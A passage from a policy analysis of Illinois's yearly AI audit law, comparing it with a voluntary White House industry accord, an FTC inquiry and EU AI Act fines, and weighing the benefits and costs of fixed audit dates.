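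### Binding rules and a voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord could bring in auditors sooner than Illinois, whose first audits are more than a year away. But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it if a company gives its auditor a narrow task or puts off the audit.

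The Illinois law is legally binding, but its penalties are small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a deep audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more than one that completed it. The main deterrent is probably the publicity of a lawsuit. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or up to $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

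Government investigations are another form of binding scrutiny. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed an industry-wide inquiry on 30 September. Investigators with legal powers may get documents that a company would withhold from an auditor. But the agency chooses when to start and what to ask, so such an inquiry can't replace a regular check.

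### The case for a fixed date, and its cost

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as part of a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their procedures work. An event-triggered audit could also require companies to show this, but a yearly date has its own advantages.

The most important advantage of yearly audits is that they happen without anyone having to decide that something has gone wrong. At both Davis-Besse and OpenAI, people saw warning signs and decided that work could continue. A yearly audit takes place regardless of such decisions, even if poor monitoring has left the developer with no incidents to report. It also doesn't imply that anyone suspects the company.

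A fixed date also lets auditors hire and train people for a known amount of work, which matters because the field has so few auditors. But the shared starting date could cause a rush. If five developers each needed six auditors for four months, the same amount of work as Apollo's pilot, and all the audits began in January 2028, they would need 30 auditors at once. If the audits were spread evenly over the year, they would need only 10.

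The Illinois audit measures each developer against its own promises, so its yearly reports can show whether one company is improving but are less useful for comparing companies. Suppose one developer promises to test its agents every week and misses five weeks, while another promises two tests a year and completes both. The first developer's report would list a deviation and the second's would not, even though the first ran 47 tests and the second ran two. Companies would be easier to compare if auditors also judged whether each framework was adequate, as the FRONTIER Act bill would require for very large developers.

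The main objection to a yearly audit is that its findings go out of date. Suppose auditors describe a company as it stood on 31 December and deliver their report at the end of March, and the company publishes it at the end of April. The findings are four months old when they appear and 16 months old just before the next report replaces them. If time horizons double every four months, the company's best models could by then handle tasks 16 times as long as those the auditors knew about. At the usual pace of major releases, it would also have released about four newer models.

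This matters less for the Illinois audit than for a test of a model's abilities, because the audit mostly covers internal controls and whether the company keeps its commitments. Brundage et al. and Gomez et al. both consider yearly reviews reasonable for subjects like these. But customers may take a clean report as evidence that the newest model is safe, even though the auditor may not have examined that model.

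A known date also gives a company time to prepare. It could tidy its records in the month before the audit or schedule its riskiest training runs for just afterwards. OSHA's inspectors avoided this problem by arriving unannounced. An auditor in Illinois could get some of the same benefit by waiting until the year has ended and then choosing at random which weeks of logs and which release decisions to examine.
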